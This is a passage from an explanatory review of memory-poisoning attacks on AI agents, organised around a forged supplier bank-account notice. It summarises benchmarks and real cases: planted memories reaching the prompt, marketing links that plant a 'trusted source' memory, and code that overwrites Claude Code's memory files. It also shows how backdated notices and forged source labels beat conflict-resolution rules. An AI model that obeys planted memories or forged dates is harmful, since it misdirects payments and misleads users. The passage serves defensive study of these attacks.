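| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 59.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5 | 82.5 | 95 | 80 |

The models differ mainly in what they store. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved few of these memories and often explicitly refused to, but it acted on 60% of them once they were in its context. To have enough cases for every model, the researchers tested the later stages separately, with the false records already in the store.

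Part of the difference comes from the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when it ran with the document format and memory tool of a Claude-style or Gemini-style assistant. Claude stayed fairly resistant to this kind of record even in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its training also contributes.

Relevance mattered just as much. In tasks unrelated to the false memory, only 13% to 18% of searches returned it. The attack success rate over the whole chain, meaning how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, was 3% to 66% for related tasks, depending on the model, and at most 5% for unrelated ones. The study's best-known figure, 60% to 89%, is in the last column of the table and leaves out every attempt that failed earlier. The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes this figure as a share of successful injections, but in the results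 table it is a share of only those cases in which the record had reached the prompt.

To change a slot, an attacker needs a relevant false record. Any question about Northgate's account is close to a record about that account, so the high retrieval rates would apply to record B.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. These figures show that the results carry over to real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because the team had picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

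### Four ways for text to become a record

How does a sentence in a document end up as a record? Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four write channels:

- **Explicit instruction.** Text in the document tells the agent to save something, and the agent complies as if the user had asked.
- **Standing policy.** The system prompt, the developer's permanent instructions to the model, tells the agent to save useful information. A false bank account in a plausible notice qualifies without any command.
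- **Compaction.** When the session gets too long or ends, a model condenses it into a summary. A claim that appears several times looks important and tends to survive.
- **Learned procedure.** The agent turns a task it has just completed into reusable instructions. If the task included a harmful step, so will the procedure.

Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases that cover six kinds of attack. In June 2026 they ran it on two agents with long-term memory, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. Their "attack success rate" is an injection success rate, the share of cases in which the store kept the harmful record. They measured how often the agent followed a record in a new session only for records that the store kept. In the table, the figure before the arrow is the injection success rate. The figure after it is the product of the two rates, which is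 the share of all cases in which the store kept the record and the agent later followed it.

| Kind of attack | Channel | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | Explicit instruction | 18% → 8% | 43% → 37% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | Explicit instruction | 68% → 9% | 76% → 70% |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45% → 5% | 85% → 59% |
| False fact in a plausible document | Standing policy | 8% → 0.5% | 65% → 27% |
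| Made-up record of a past success | Standing policy | 32% → 4% | 73% → 26% |
| Harmful step in a procedure | Learned procedure | Not applicable | 58% → 36% |

The same model produced the results in both columns, so the gap comes from the design of the agents. HERMES saves more readily and condenses its memory once it reaches only 2,200 characters. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves saved memory only when its model runs a search. These differences improve HERMES's recall of true and false records equally.

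The fourth row matters most for Northgate. A forged notice about a new account contains no command, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions is unlikely to catch it. OpenClaw stored such facts in 8% of cases and HERMES in 65%.

The test was somewhat artificial because the researchers gave the agent the text of emails, Slack messages and web pages in a labeled block and told it to treat the contents as untrusted. Other models, and agents that fetch such material themselves, may behave differently.

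### How long a false record keeps its influence

MPBench checks one later session, but a store keeps changing after an attack. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) therefore follows false records through 155 long series of tasks, in which an agent handles banking, travel, Slack messages or office work. The attacker adds one piece of text to the result of a single tool call and does nothing more. Yang and colleagues had a model improve this text for each memory system through trial runs in a separate test environment.

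The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems and the improved text. The attack came in the first session and the later tasks stayed in the same field, except in the last column. "Stored" includes rewritten and partial versions of the text.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Series with at least one affected task | The same, with a long prior history |
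|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% | 45% |

The fourth column gives the attack success rate over all later tasks. Yang and colleagues instead use the term for whether the agent obeys the text in the session in which it first reads it. Graphiti kept something from every attack, but the attacks on it affected the fewest later tasks. In one banking run with the unimproved text, it stored the attacker's exact words, but searches returned only short facts about relations between things, which didn't include those words.

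For the last column, Yang and colleagues loaded each store with about 48 ordinary conversations before the tasks began, and drew the tasks from all four fields. Nearly as many false records got in as without the history, but they competed with more records in searches. Letta's searches returned them in 8% of later sessions, compared with 56% in otherwise similar series without the history. The health-record study found a similar effect from honest records, with older models and on a smaller scale. With Memora, the false record affected only 5% of later tasks, but it showed up at least once in 45% of the series, and one affected task is enough for an attacker who wants to send a single payment to the wrong account.

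False records also multiplied in all five systems. When the agent followed one, it saved an account of what it had done, which could become a second record with the same harmful content. Deleting the original would leave its copies in place, and a rule that counts agreeing records would treat them as support.

### Outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence of real use comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant advertising in an assistant's memory. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. The prompt is part of a link, often behind a button for summarising a page. Clicking the link opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company, for example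 as a trusted source.

This method gives an outsider the same authority as a user. The company wrote the prompt, but the assistant receives it as the reader's own message, so even an author field assigned by the system would name the reader. A record that calls a company a trusted source could also lead the assistant to favor that company's claims when they conflict with someone else's.

Microsoft counted all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. Every case involved a real business rather than criminals, but the method takes little skill because free code and website plugins exist for it.

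Cisco disclosed a different kind of attack, on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls the attack MemoryTrap. Claude Code kept its memories in text files and loaded the first 200 lines into the system prompt. Cisco's researchers built a software project that ran their code when installed. Once the user approved the installation, the code overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. In the demonstration, the agent then advised the user to put a secret key directly into shared source code and gave no warning.

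The installed code had direct write access, so no rule based on metadata would have helped. An attacker who can run code on someone's computer can also do plenty of harm without touching the agent's memory. In Claude Code 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped putting user memories into the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user and any program running as the user, and that users are responsible for checking what they install.

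Neither case shows a criminal profiting from a false record. Dash and colleagues mention two other real-world incidents, involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, but both were demonstrations by security researchers. Yang and colleagues briefly cite a May 2026 report by the security firm Socket on a cryptocurrency-stealing program that spread through 34 software packages. That was a real attack, but they don't explain what part agent memory played in it. O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) still presented the technique mainly as something researchers were warning about.

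On this evidence, marketers already use memory poisoning, but its use for theft has largely been confined to the laboratory. The lack of known thefts is only weak reassurance, because a firm that paid the wrong Northgate account would probably treat it as ordinary invoice fraud and never check its agent's memory.

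## Settling conflicts by date, and false dates

The recency rule chooses the newest of the conflicting records. It comes in two versions, since a record has two dates:

- **Latest valid time.** Of the records whose valid time has begun, choose the one whose valid time began last.
- **Latest recording time.** Choose the record that the store received last. This is the rule that Wang calls last writer wins.

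Both versions work well when a fact changes and the change is reported honestly. If a supplier changes banks three times and promptly tells the firm each time, the last notice gives the current bank and the earlier ones give past banks, so both versions select the same record. They can select different records when a report arrives late or out of order.

Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTxn*, write the rule as a formula:

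Resolve(C) = the record q in C with the largest ν(q)

C is the set of conflicting records for one slot, and ν(q) is the date or serial number the application uses to order records. The paper calls this a "recency-as-truth contract" and states that the formula applies a chronology but does not establish what is true. On the FactConsolidation benchmark, where the latest fact always counts as correct, MemTxn had the highest average score with each of the twelve configurations of the answering model.

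MemTxn also checks each new record against its source before storing it. Every word of the new value must appear in the cited passage, in the same order. In a test, this check accepted all 60 sound records and rejected all 179 that the researchers had corrupted, for example by inserting a "not". A record based on a forged notice from Northgate would still pass, because the notice contains the account number ending in 9082.

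### How Zep closes an older fact

Zep uses both dates. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe the procedure, which runs in Graphiti, the engine behind the product:

1. A message arrives with a reference time, normally the moment when someone sent it.
2. A model extracts the facts and works out their start dates from the wording and the reference time. If the text gives only a year, the start date is 1 January of that year, and if nothing indicates a date, the field stays blank.
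3. A model compares each new fact with existing facts of similar meaning and looks for contradictions.
4. If two contradictory facts overlap in time, the software sets the end date of the old fact to the start date of the new one. In a separate field, it notes when it made this change.

When record B arrives, record A therefore gets an end date of 2 April. Graphiti gives priority to new information, so the fact that arrives later wins, and the date in its text determines when the other fact stops being valid. Read literally, step 4 means that a backdated notice with a start date of 1 February would end record A a month before it began.

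Rasmussen and colleagues, who work for Zep, compared its memory system with giving the model the full chat history. With GPT-4o, the system raised accuracy from 45.1% to 62.4% on questions about time and from 78.2% to 83.3% on questions about updated facts. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on updated facts fell slightly, from 76.9% to 74.4%. The tests ended in January 2025, so both models are old. The results suggest that dated facts help more with questions about when something happened than with finding the current value.

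### What a false date can do

Record B has the later valid time and the later recording time, so both versions of the rule send Northgate's money to the account ending in 9082. The versions differ in how they handle what happens next, and the table shows which account each would select on 10 April. Record A is in the store in every case.

| What else reaches the store | Latest valid time | Latest recording time |
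|---|---|---|
| A forged notice on 2 April, dated 2 April | 9082 | 9082 |
| The same notice, then the finance manager confirms 4417 on 5 April | 4417 | 4417 |
| A forged notice on 2 April, dated 9 April, then the finance manager confirms 4417 on 5 April | 9082 | 4417 |
| A forged notice on 2 April, the confirmation on 5 April, then a second forged notice on 6 April, dated 6 April | 9082 | 9082 |
| No forgery, but on 9 April the agent reads a February contract that lists an old account ending in 2050 | 4417 | 2050 |

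In the third row, the attacker beats a correction before anyone has made it. If the store takes valid time from the text, the attacker can choose a date just before the next payment, which makes the finance manager's confirmation look out of date. Without the condition that valid time must have begun, the attacker wouldn't need to guess the payment date, because a notice dated 2099 would always take precedence.

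A recording time that the system assigns prevents this, because the attacker can't make the forged notice appear to have arrived on 9 April. But it still favours whoever writes last, so an attacker who knows when an invoice is due can send the notice shortly before. Recording time also gives the wrong answer for the honest case in the last row, where valid time gives the right one.

Zep's *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* calls false event times a common way to replace verified facts. It recommends recording separately when something happened and when the application accepted the claim. In Zep, text can influence the first date but not the second, unless a model has direct write access to the store. This stops an attacker from hiding when a false claim arrived, but the article acknowledges that the false fact still displaces the verified one in current search results until someone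 restores the verified fact by hand.

### Late reports

Stores use dates in text, even though they are easy to fake, because a message can arrive after the change it describes. Suppose that on Friday 10 April, the real Northgate writes, "We moved to a new bank last Tuesday." The change happened on 7 April. If the firm paid an invoice on 8 April, the money went to the old account, and only the date in the text shows that the account was already out of date. A store that relied on recording time would show that payment as correct.

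Graphiti is built for such cases. Its *temporal model* page gives the example of a January 2024 podcast, processed in March 2025, which announces that Alice is joining a company. Graphiti gives the fact the January date because the application supplies that date as the reference time. If the application copies the date from the document, the document's writer controls it.

Later messages can also change dates. In an example from Zep, a user mentions buying a phone in July and then says it was August, and Graphiti corrects the start date of the existing fact. This is the right way to handle an honest correction, but it also means that someone who can't remove a record may still be able to change its dates.

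The conversion rules can put honest writers at a disadvantage. If Northgate truthfully writes that it "changed banks in 2026", Zep's prompt converts the date to 1 January 2026. Under the latest-valid-time rule, this report would lose to record A if A were dated 3 March 2026, but a forged notice with an exact date in April would beat A.

A store can keep the date in the text without using it to settle the conflict. For example, it could save 7 April as the start of the new account's period but still require other evidence, such as the sender's identity, before replacing the old account.

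### How much a date sways a model

A date may influence a model even without a rule to prefer the newest record. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested this on search results. They used keyword search to retrieve 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two public test collections, then had a language model rank the passages by relevance.

The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier than the one below it, so the top passage appeared to be from 1926. Then the model ranked the list again.

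They tested seven models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. With all seven, the top ten passages had newer dates on average after the second ranking, by 0.8 years for the larger Qwen2.5 and up to 4.8 years for the smaller Llama 3. One passage moved 95 places. A complete reversal of the list would have shifted the top ten by 90 years, so the dates had a small effect on the rankings overall.

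Even this modest shift may be an overestimate. The top ten passages started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling that brought in others would make the top ten newer. The comparison did not include a second ranking without dates, which would have shown how much the order changes on its own.

A second experiment was closer to a conflict between two records. Each model chose which of two passages was more relevant, although human judges had rated them equally relevant. The researchers dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked again. On average, the smaller Llama 3 switched in 25% of cases and the larger in 21%, while the smaller Qwen2.5 switched in 12% and the larger in 9%. The researchers didn't repeat the test with the dates swapped, so some of these switches might have happened with any added text. The passages also didn't contradict each other, and the models had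 to judge relevance, not truth.

All seven models date from 2023 and 2024. Within each family, the larger models were generally less affected, so current models may also be less affected, but the experiment can't establish that. A 2026 study tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, on the related problem of conflicting records without dates.

### Old records that keep winning

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied the opposite failure, in which an agent follows a record that its store has already revoked (marked as no longer in force). They tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Mem0, LangMem, Cognee and the community edition of Zep.

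Each store received an old instruction that allowed something harmful and a new one that prohibited it. For example, an old company rule let agents send personal data to outside vendors, and its replacement banned this. The researchers wrote nine such pairs and ran each one ten times with each of nine models, for 810 trials per set-up. The models saw the text of the records but not their dates or status.

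In one version of the test, the researchers tried to put the records into the store with the old one already revoked. In the other, they supplied plain text that described the change, and the system had to work out for itself that the old record no longer applied. They found three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| The store never marks the old record | Cognee, LangMem and Mem0, which marked none of the nine when given plain text |
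| The store marks the record but doesn't show the mark to the application | Zep's community edition, which marked the old record in six of nine cases |
| The application can see the mark, but the search ignores it | Graphiti by default, and Mem0 with its usual filter switched off |

The researchers measured the full effect for the third failure. Both systems returned the revoked record every time and ranked it above its replacement. The agent then took the harmful action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with Mem0. Rates for individual models ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33%. Telling the agent to disregard superseded facts lowered the overall rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%, presumably because nothing in the prompt showed which facts were superseded.

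The wording of the test cases affects these numbers. Shen and colleagues note that the old rules tended to be more absolute than the new ones, which may explain why the old rules ranked first. The harmful action was also more common in scenarios with no safety rule in the system prompt (81.0%) than in those with one (12.9%), although the two groups differed in other ways.

The simplest remedy is to leave revoked records out of search results. In this test, the agent took no harmful actions in 1,620 trials when they were left out. Mem0 excludes them by default, so an application that keeps the default setting is protected as long as the store has marked the old record as revoked.

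This filter relies on the mark being correct, and the study included no forged records. If record B causes the store to mark record A as superseded, the filter removes the correct account from the prompt and leaves only the one ending in 9082. Without the filter, the prompt would contain both numbers. The filter protects against outdated records but therefore makes a successful forgery more effective.

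The filter also can't undo what an agent has already written. In a follow-up test with Graphiti, agents that had followed the old rule saved notes of their decisions. When the researchers wrote these notes directly into the store as current records, later agents took the harmful action in 72% to 83% of runs, even with the filter on. When the notes instead went through Graphiti's ordinary process for adding memories, which discarded most of them, the rate was 7.5% to 12.8%.

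For stores with missing marks, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the store and the agent. It removes marked records, compares the rest in pairs, and withholds the older record when two conflict. An early version treated the order of the search results as a sign of age. In one store without dates, it hid the current rule and raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records if it can't determine which is older. With Zep, it reduced harmful actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. The guard still treats the newer record as correct, so it would withhold record A.

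### Waiting for repeated evidence

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, propose a rule that doesn't let a single new record revoke an old one. TEPA counts the observations that support a stored value (s) and those that conflict with it (f), and uses them to estimate how likely the value is to be current:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The store revokes a value if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. It also revokes a value if the recent success rate drops below 0.34, once there are at least three results for that slot. A new value needs three supporting observations to become a candidate, and must then reach a q of 0.6 or pass a trial. Revoked values stay in an archive but no longer appear in searches.

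If four successful payments support record A, its q is 5/6, or 0.83. One forged notice that counted as a conflicting observation would lower q to 5/7, or 0.71, and A would stay in use. Under the first test alone, it would take eleven such notices to revoke A. The second test uses only recent results, so it can revoke A much sooner.

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on several kinds of change. In the first two tests, an agent had to choose the right tool for a task, and the right choice later changed. In the third, a user's preferences changed. The fourth was a short version of FactConsolidation with single-hop questions. The table gives the percentage of correct results. For the first three tests, it counts only results from after the old value became wrong.

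| Test | Keep every record | No memory | Last writer wins | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool choice | 21.0 | 30.9 | 21.0 | 95.0 |
| Tool choice with real files | 20.3 | 29.8 | 20.3 | 95.0 |
| Changed preferences | 13.8 | 83.7 | Not reported | 87.2 |
| FactConsolidation | 58.3 | Not reported | 89.0 | 89.0 |

In the first three tests, keeping every record was worse than having no memory. Last writer wins did equally badly at tool choice, but only because this version saved nothing except successful experiences. The agent kept trying the old tool and failing, so it had nothing new to save. On FactConsolidation, where the text states each new value directly, last writer wins did as well as TEPA.

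Fixed programs made the choices in the first three tests, so those results show how the store behaves, not how a language model would use it. The preference test used a fuller version of TEPA that tries out new values before adopting them. This version did no better over the whole test than having no memory.

TEPA also depends on assigning each observation to the right slot. When 20% of the slot labels were wrong, its score in the simulated test fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. TEPA scored 0% on a much longer version of FactConsolidation, compared with 35% for a method that kept every record.

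None of these tests involved an attacker. How well TEPA would resist one depends on what counts as an observation. If each notice about Northgate's account counts, an attacker can send several. The result of a task is harder to fake, but a payment to the attacker's account would also appear to succeed, at least until Northgate reported that its invoice was unpaid.

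## Settling conflicts by source or author, and false attribution

A store can also settle conflicts by ranking sources. If it ranks the finance manager above an unknown sender, record A wins no matter how new record B is. This avoids the weakness of the date rules, but only if each record's source is identified correctly.

### Channel, author and cited source

People use the word "source" for three different things:

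- **Channel:** the route by which content reached the agent, such as a user's message, an email or the output of a tool.
- **Author:** the person or program named in the record's author field.
- **Cited source:** whatever the text itself gives as its origin, such as "according to Northgate's supplier portal".

The receiving software can observe the channel and, as in MemClaw, assign the author. But the cited source is part of the text, so anyone can write anything there unless the store checks it, for example with a digital signature.

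Suppose record B began as a forged email that the agent read and saved.

| | Correct entry for record B | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Incoming email | The receiving software |
| Author | The invoice agent | The login system |
| Cited source | Northgate's supplier portal | The attacker |

The software filled record B's only source field from the text, so a rule that ranks the portal above manual entries would choose record B, even though the attacker hasn't broken into the portal or stolen a password.

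### Ranking channels: LEDGER

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory for coding agents that ranks each fact's trustworthiness by its channel, meaning the kind of event it came from. A language model extracts the facts, but fixed rules choose between them.

| Level | Kind of event | Reason for the level | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | User message, tool result, code change | Users know their own set-up, and tools and code changes show the system directly | Introduce a value or replace any value |
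| 2 | Document | Often right, but may be out of date | Introduce a value or replace one of level 2 or lower |
| 1 | The assistant's own message or tool call | A guess or an intention | Neither |

When a new claim about a slot arrives, the store applies one of five rules:

- **Introduce:** if the slot is empty and the claim has level 2 or 3, it becomes the current value.
- **Hold:** if the slot is empty and the claim has level 1, the store keeps it as unconfirmed until a more trusted source states a value.
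- **Restate:** if the claim matches the current value, the store notes the additional event and keeps the higher of the two trust levels.
- **Supersede:** if the value is different and its source is at least as trusted, the store ends the old value's period and starts a new one.
- **Dispute:** if the value is different and its source is less trusted, the store keeps it for audits but never returns it in a search.

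Trust therefore comes first, and between equally trusted sources the later claim wins. Islam and colleagues trace the rules on one slot, the database that a payments service uses:

| Day | Event | Value | Rule | Current value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | PostgreSQL 14 | Introduce | PostgreSQL 14 |
| 3 | README, a file that describes the project | Postgres 12 | Dispute | PostgreSQL 14 |
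| 5 | User message | PostgreSQL 14 | Restate | PostgreSQL 14 |
| 9 | Log of a database migration | PostgreSQL 16 | Supersede | PostgreSQL 16 |
| 12 | User asks the agent to forget the database | | Deletion, a separate operation | None |

Last writer wins would have failed on day 3, when the outdated README arrived. LEDGER also keeps the history, so a question asked on day 10 about day 6 still gets the answer PostgreSQL 14.

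The researchers compared this design with full replay, which puts the entire history into the prompt and leaves the choice to the model. They generated simulated coding projects with planted changes and contradictions, and GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions in every case. LEDGER+EP, a version that searches the raw conversation if the store has no matching fact, answered 94.3% of questions correctly on the histories used during development, compared with 82.1% for full replay. On new histories, the scores were 91.1% and 83.3%.

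The difference was largest for the 67 development questions that tested contradictions between the user and a less trusted source. LEDGER without the extra search answered 62 of them correctly, and full replay answered 31. In a longer, 540-day simulation, full replay's score fell from 89.4% to 70.5% as the history grew, while LEDGER+EP stayed between 89.7% and 96.2%. On 210 questions from LongMemEval, which mostly ask for one detail among unrelated chats, the better version of LEDGER+EP only tied with full replay at 74.8%, while using about 1% as much text.

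These results depend on the assumption, which Islam and colleagues state, that the ranking matches how reliable the sources really are. Their simulated projects guarantee this, because the planted contradictions come only from documents and the assistant. They acknowledge that the test measures whether a memory follows the policy, not whether the policy is right. They didn't try a different ranking, but they did try a stricter rule that also held back first values from documents. That rule led to nine fewer correct answers and prevented no errors, though none of the documents came from an attacker.

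### When a web page counts as a tool result

LEDGER has no separate category for web pages or emails. An agent typically gets a web page by calling a browsing tool, so software that sorts events by their technical form would class the page as a tool result, at level 3. A developer sorting by authorship would class it as a document, at level 2.

Islam and colleagues didn't test this case, so the table shows what their rules imply if the agent reads a forged page that gives Northgate's account as 9082.

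| What the store already holds | Page classed as a document | Page classed as a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| 4417, from the finance manager (level 3) | Dispute: 4417 stays | Supersede: 9082 wins |
| 4417, from a genuine invoice (level 2) | Supersede: 9082 wins | Supersede: 9082 wins |
| No account for Northgate | Introduce: 9082 | Introduce: 9082 |

The classification protects the firm only when a person has already entered the right number, as in the top row. It also affects how easily the firm can recover. The next genuine invoice replaces a forged value at level 2. At level 3, the store treats that invoice as a dispute, and the forged value stays until the finance manager or another level 3 source corrects it.

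Islam and colleagues note in general terms that a wrong tool result overrides the user. Their reason for trusting tools makes sense for a migration log, which comes from a system the user controls, but not for a page that a stranger wrote, because a browsing tool returns whatever is on the page. A safer policy would rank a tool's output by who can write to the source it reads.

Some systems already trust tools less. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, describes Aegis, a memory system that classes tool output, web content and other agents' writes as untrusted. A writer may give a record a lower trust label than its own, but never a higher one. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) identifies source authority as one way falsehoods got into shared memory in its experiments.

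Low trust in a source also delays the use of true information. If Northgate really changes banks and announces it in a letter, LEDGER files the new account as disputed, and the agent keeps paying the old one until the finance manager confirms the change. That delay is probably acceptable for bank accounts, but it could make the memory useless for facts that change every week, such as who is on call.

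Karunanidhi measured this in Aegis, which adds a trust score to a similarity score when it ranks search results. With the original weights, trust could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false records had a similarity advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the expected questions. The trust score therefore had no detectable effect.

Karunanidhi then gave trust more weight. Untrusted records now lost 0.245 points, while similarity could add at most 0.45, so an untrusted record needed a similarity lead of 0.245 / 0.45 = 0.54 to outrank a trusted one. In a test where most untrusted content was harmless, this raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But when the correct evidence had come through an untrusted channel, the ranking excluded all of it for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would have worked in both situations,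 and suggests reserving places in the search results instead of lowering scores, which nobody has built yet.

Other designs estimate reliability from wording, such as by giving "I think" less weight than a flat statement. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found that these designs could give a confidently worded false record a reliability score of 0.96 out of 1. Singh's remedy is to also score the channel a record arrives through and use the lower of the two scores. If incoming email had a score of 0.3, the forged notice would get min(0.3, 0.96) = 0.3. Wording can then no longer raise a record's score above its channel's, but someone still has to choose the right score for each channel.

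### Ranking authors

A store can rank authors instead of channels. Shi, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Memories Are Equal*, do this for research groups, where the store holds both team records, such as meeting decisions, and the notes of individual members. In one of their examples, the team stops work on a compound because it is toxic, while a member's lab log from the same week describes preparing it for more tests. If two retrieved records contradict each other, the system keeps the one with the higher priority:

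priority = α × (1 if it is a team record, otherwise 0) + β × (1 if it is still valid, otherwise 0) + γ × recency

The weights α, β and γ are positive, and recency depends on when the system last updated the record. Other things being equal, a team record takes precedence over an individual one. The system also uses team records earlier to rewrite individual records that conflict with them, but it keeps the original text.

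In simulated projects about lung injury, the system's outdated-retrieval rate for the top five results was 14.2%, compared with 23.8% for the next best method. The test treated team decisions as authoritative and included no attacker. If an attacker got a false statement into the meeting minutes, it would override members' correct notes, and the system could then rewrite those notes to match it.

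### Earned reputation

The rankings so far are fixed in advance, but a store can instead adjust its trust in each writer based on the writer's behaviour. In *SuperLocalMemory*, Bhardwaj (2026) describes a store on the user's own computer that several agents share. Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1. Consistent writes and a low error rate raise it, while contradictory writes, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity lower it. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete records. The store in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) also updates each writer's credibility over time.

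In Bhardwaj's experiments, the score is α / (α + β), where α grows with good behaviour and β with bad. Agents start with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives 0.67. After 200 operations, an agent that had misbehaved from the start scored 0.048, and the honest agents averaged 0.946.

In a harder test, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began writing contradictory content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for the store to block it. No honest agent lost access in any of the tests.

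This defence works against a long campaign, but an attacker who wants to redirect a single payment may need only one false record. When the agent writes that record, its score is still about 0.9, so the store accepts the record and saves the high score with it. Blocking the agent later doesn't remove the records it has already written. However, the store keeps track of each record's author, so someone could find and check all the records from that agent.

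The design description uses a different formula from the experiments, which gives a rough idea of how slowly an agent may be blocked. Under this formula, agents start at 1.0, and each event changes the score by δ / (1 + 0.01n), where n is the number of earlier events and δ is −0.02 for a contradictory write. A new agent that wrote only contradictions would drop below 0.3 after about 42 of them. If it first collected 100 good events, and if scores can't exceed 1.0, it would take about 84, so a good history roughly doubles the number of false records an attacker can write.

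The score also doesn't affect search rankings yet, so once record B is in the store, a low score won't rank it below record A. Contradiction is an ambiguous signal, because an agent that correctly reports Northgate's new bank also contradicts the store. Reputation doesn't help much against an outsider either. If a reliable agent reads the forged email and saves it, record B gets that agent's good score.

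### A trusted record about the wrong thing

Even a correct preference for trusted sources fails if the search doesn't find the right slot. *FluctlightDB* (Ganesh S, 2026) tested this with 50 invented conflicts. In each, a verified fact from a ledger or tool contradicted an unverified claim from a chat, for example about a wallet balance or a delivery. The database ranks verified records higher.

When each conflict had its own store, the right verified record came first in all 50 cases. When all 100 records shared one store, it came first in only 9 (18%). According to Ganesh S, the preference for verified records still worked, but the search confused cases that shared words such as "balance" or "quota" and returned a record from the wrong case. A firm with hundreds of suppliers could have a similar problem, because its store would hold hundreds of verified bank accounts in nearly identical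 sentences.

The test was small, and its author wrote the cases. The July 2026 version of the database had no fix. LEDGER reduces this risk by identifying the slot before it looks at any values, but it found no matching slot for 20 of the 47 questions it got wrong in development.

### How models choose between named sources

If the store passes both records to the model with their sources, the model's own tendencies affect how it settles the conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured these tendencies in 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

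The study created 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, places, products and other things. The two tables in each pair differed in one value. For example, one table gave a woman named Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, and the other gave it as 14 August 1987. Because she doesn't exist, the models couldn't know the answer from training. Each model had to choose between the two values, first without sources and then with an invented source above each table. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users.

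The researchers calculated the preference for a source from the probability that the model assigned to each answer:

preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% without sources. If the probability rises to 70% when a civil registry is named above table A and a social media user above table B, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this over all pairs and presented the tables in both orders, because many models favour a table based on whether it comes first or second.

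All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having no source. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven models preferred both government and newspapers to either kind of individual. Models also tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers, but academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

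The ranking barely changed when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Most models gave this option a low probability, although nothing in the prompt could settle the question. A model's direct answer about which source is more credible predicted its choices imperfectly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significant but opposite to the one shown by the model's choices.

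The experiment provides little evidence of how often a forged source would fool a deployed agent. The models were fairly small by current standards and couldn't reason step by step or look anything up. The researchers measured the probabilities of two answer letters instead of letting the models write a reply. An agent that handles invoices may have instructions about whom to trust, other evidence to weigh and the option of asking a person. The two values were also equally plausible by design, and every table had a clear label, which real records often lack.

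A false source label does seem useful to an attacker, because all of the source names were invented and the labels alone still changed the models' answers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also found that models systematically favour certain sources, and calls for safeguards against brand impersonation. However, *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents acting on stored memories obeyed claims with a source, with no source and with a forged authoritative source alike. These agents responded to how confidently the claims were worded. A forged source may therefore matter more when a model compares two labelled records than when it acts on one.

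Schuster and colleagues also found that repetition could reverse the ranking. They set a government source against social media users and repeated the users' version in three ways:

| How the prompt presented the social media version | Average shift in preference | Which source the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
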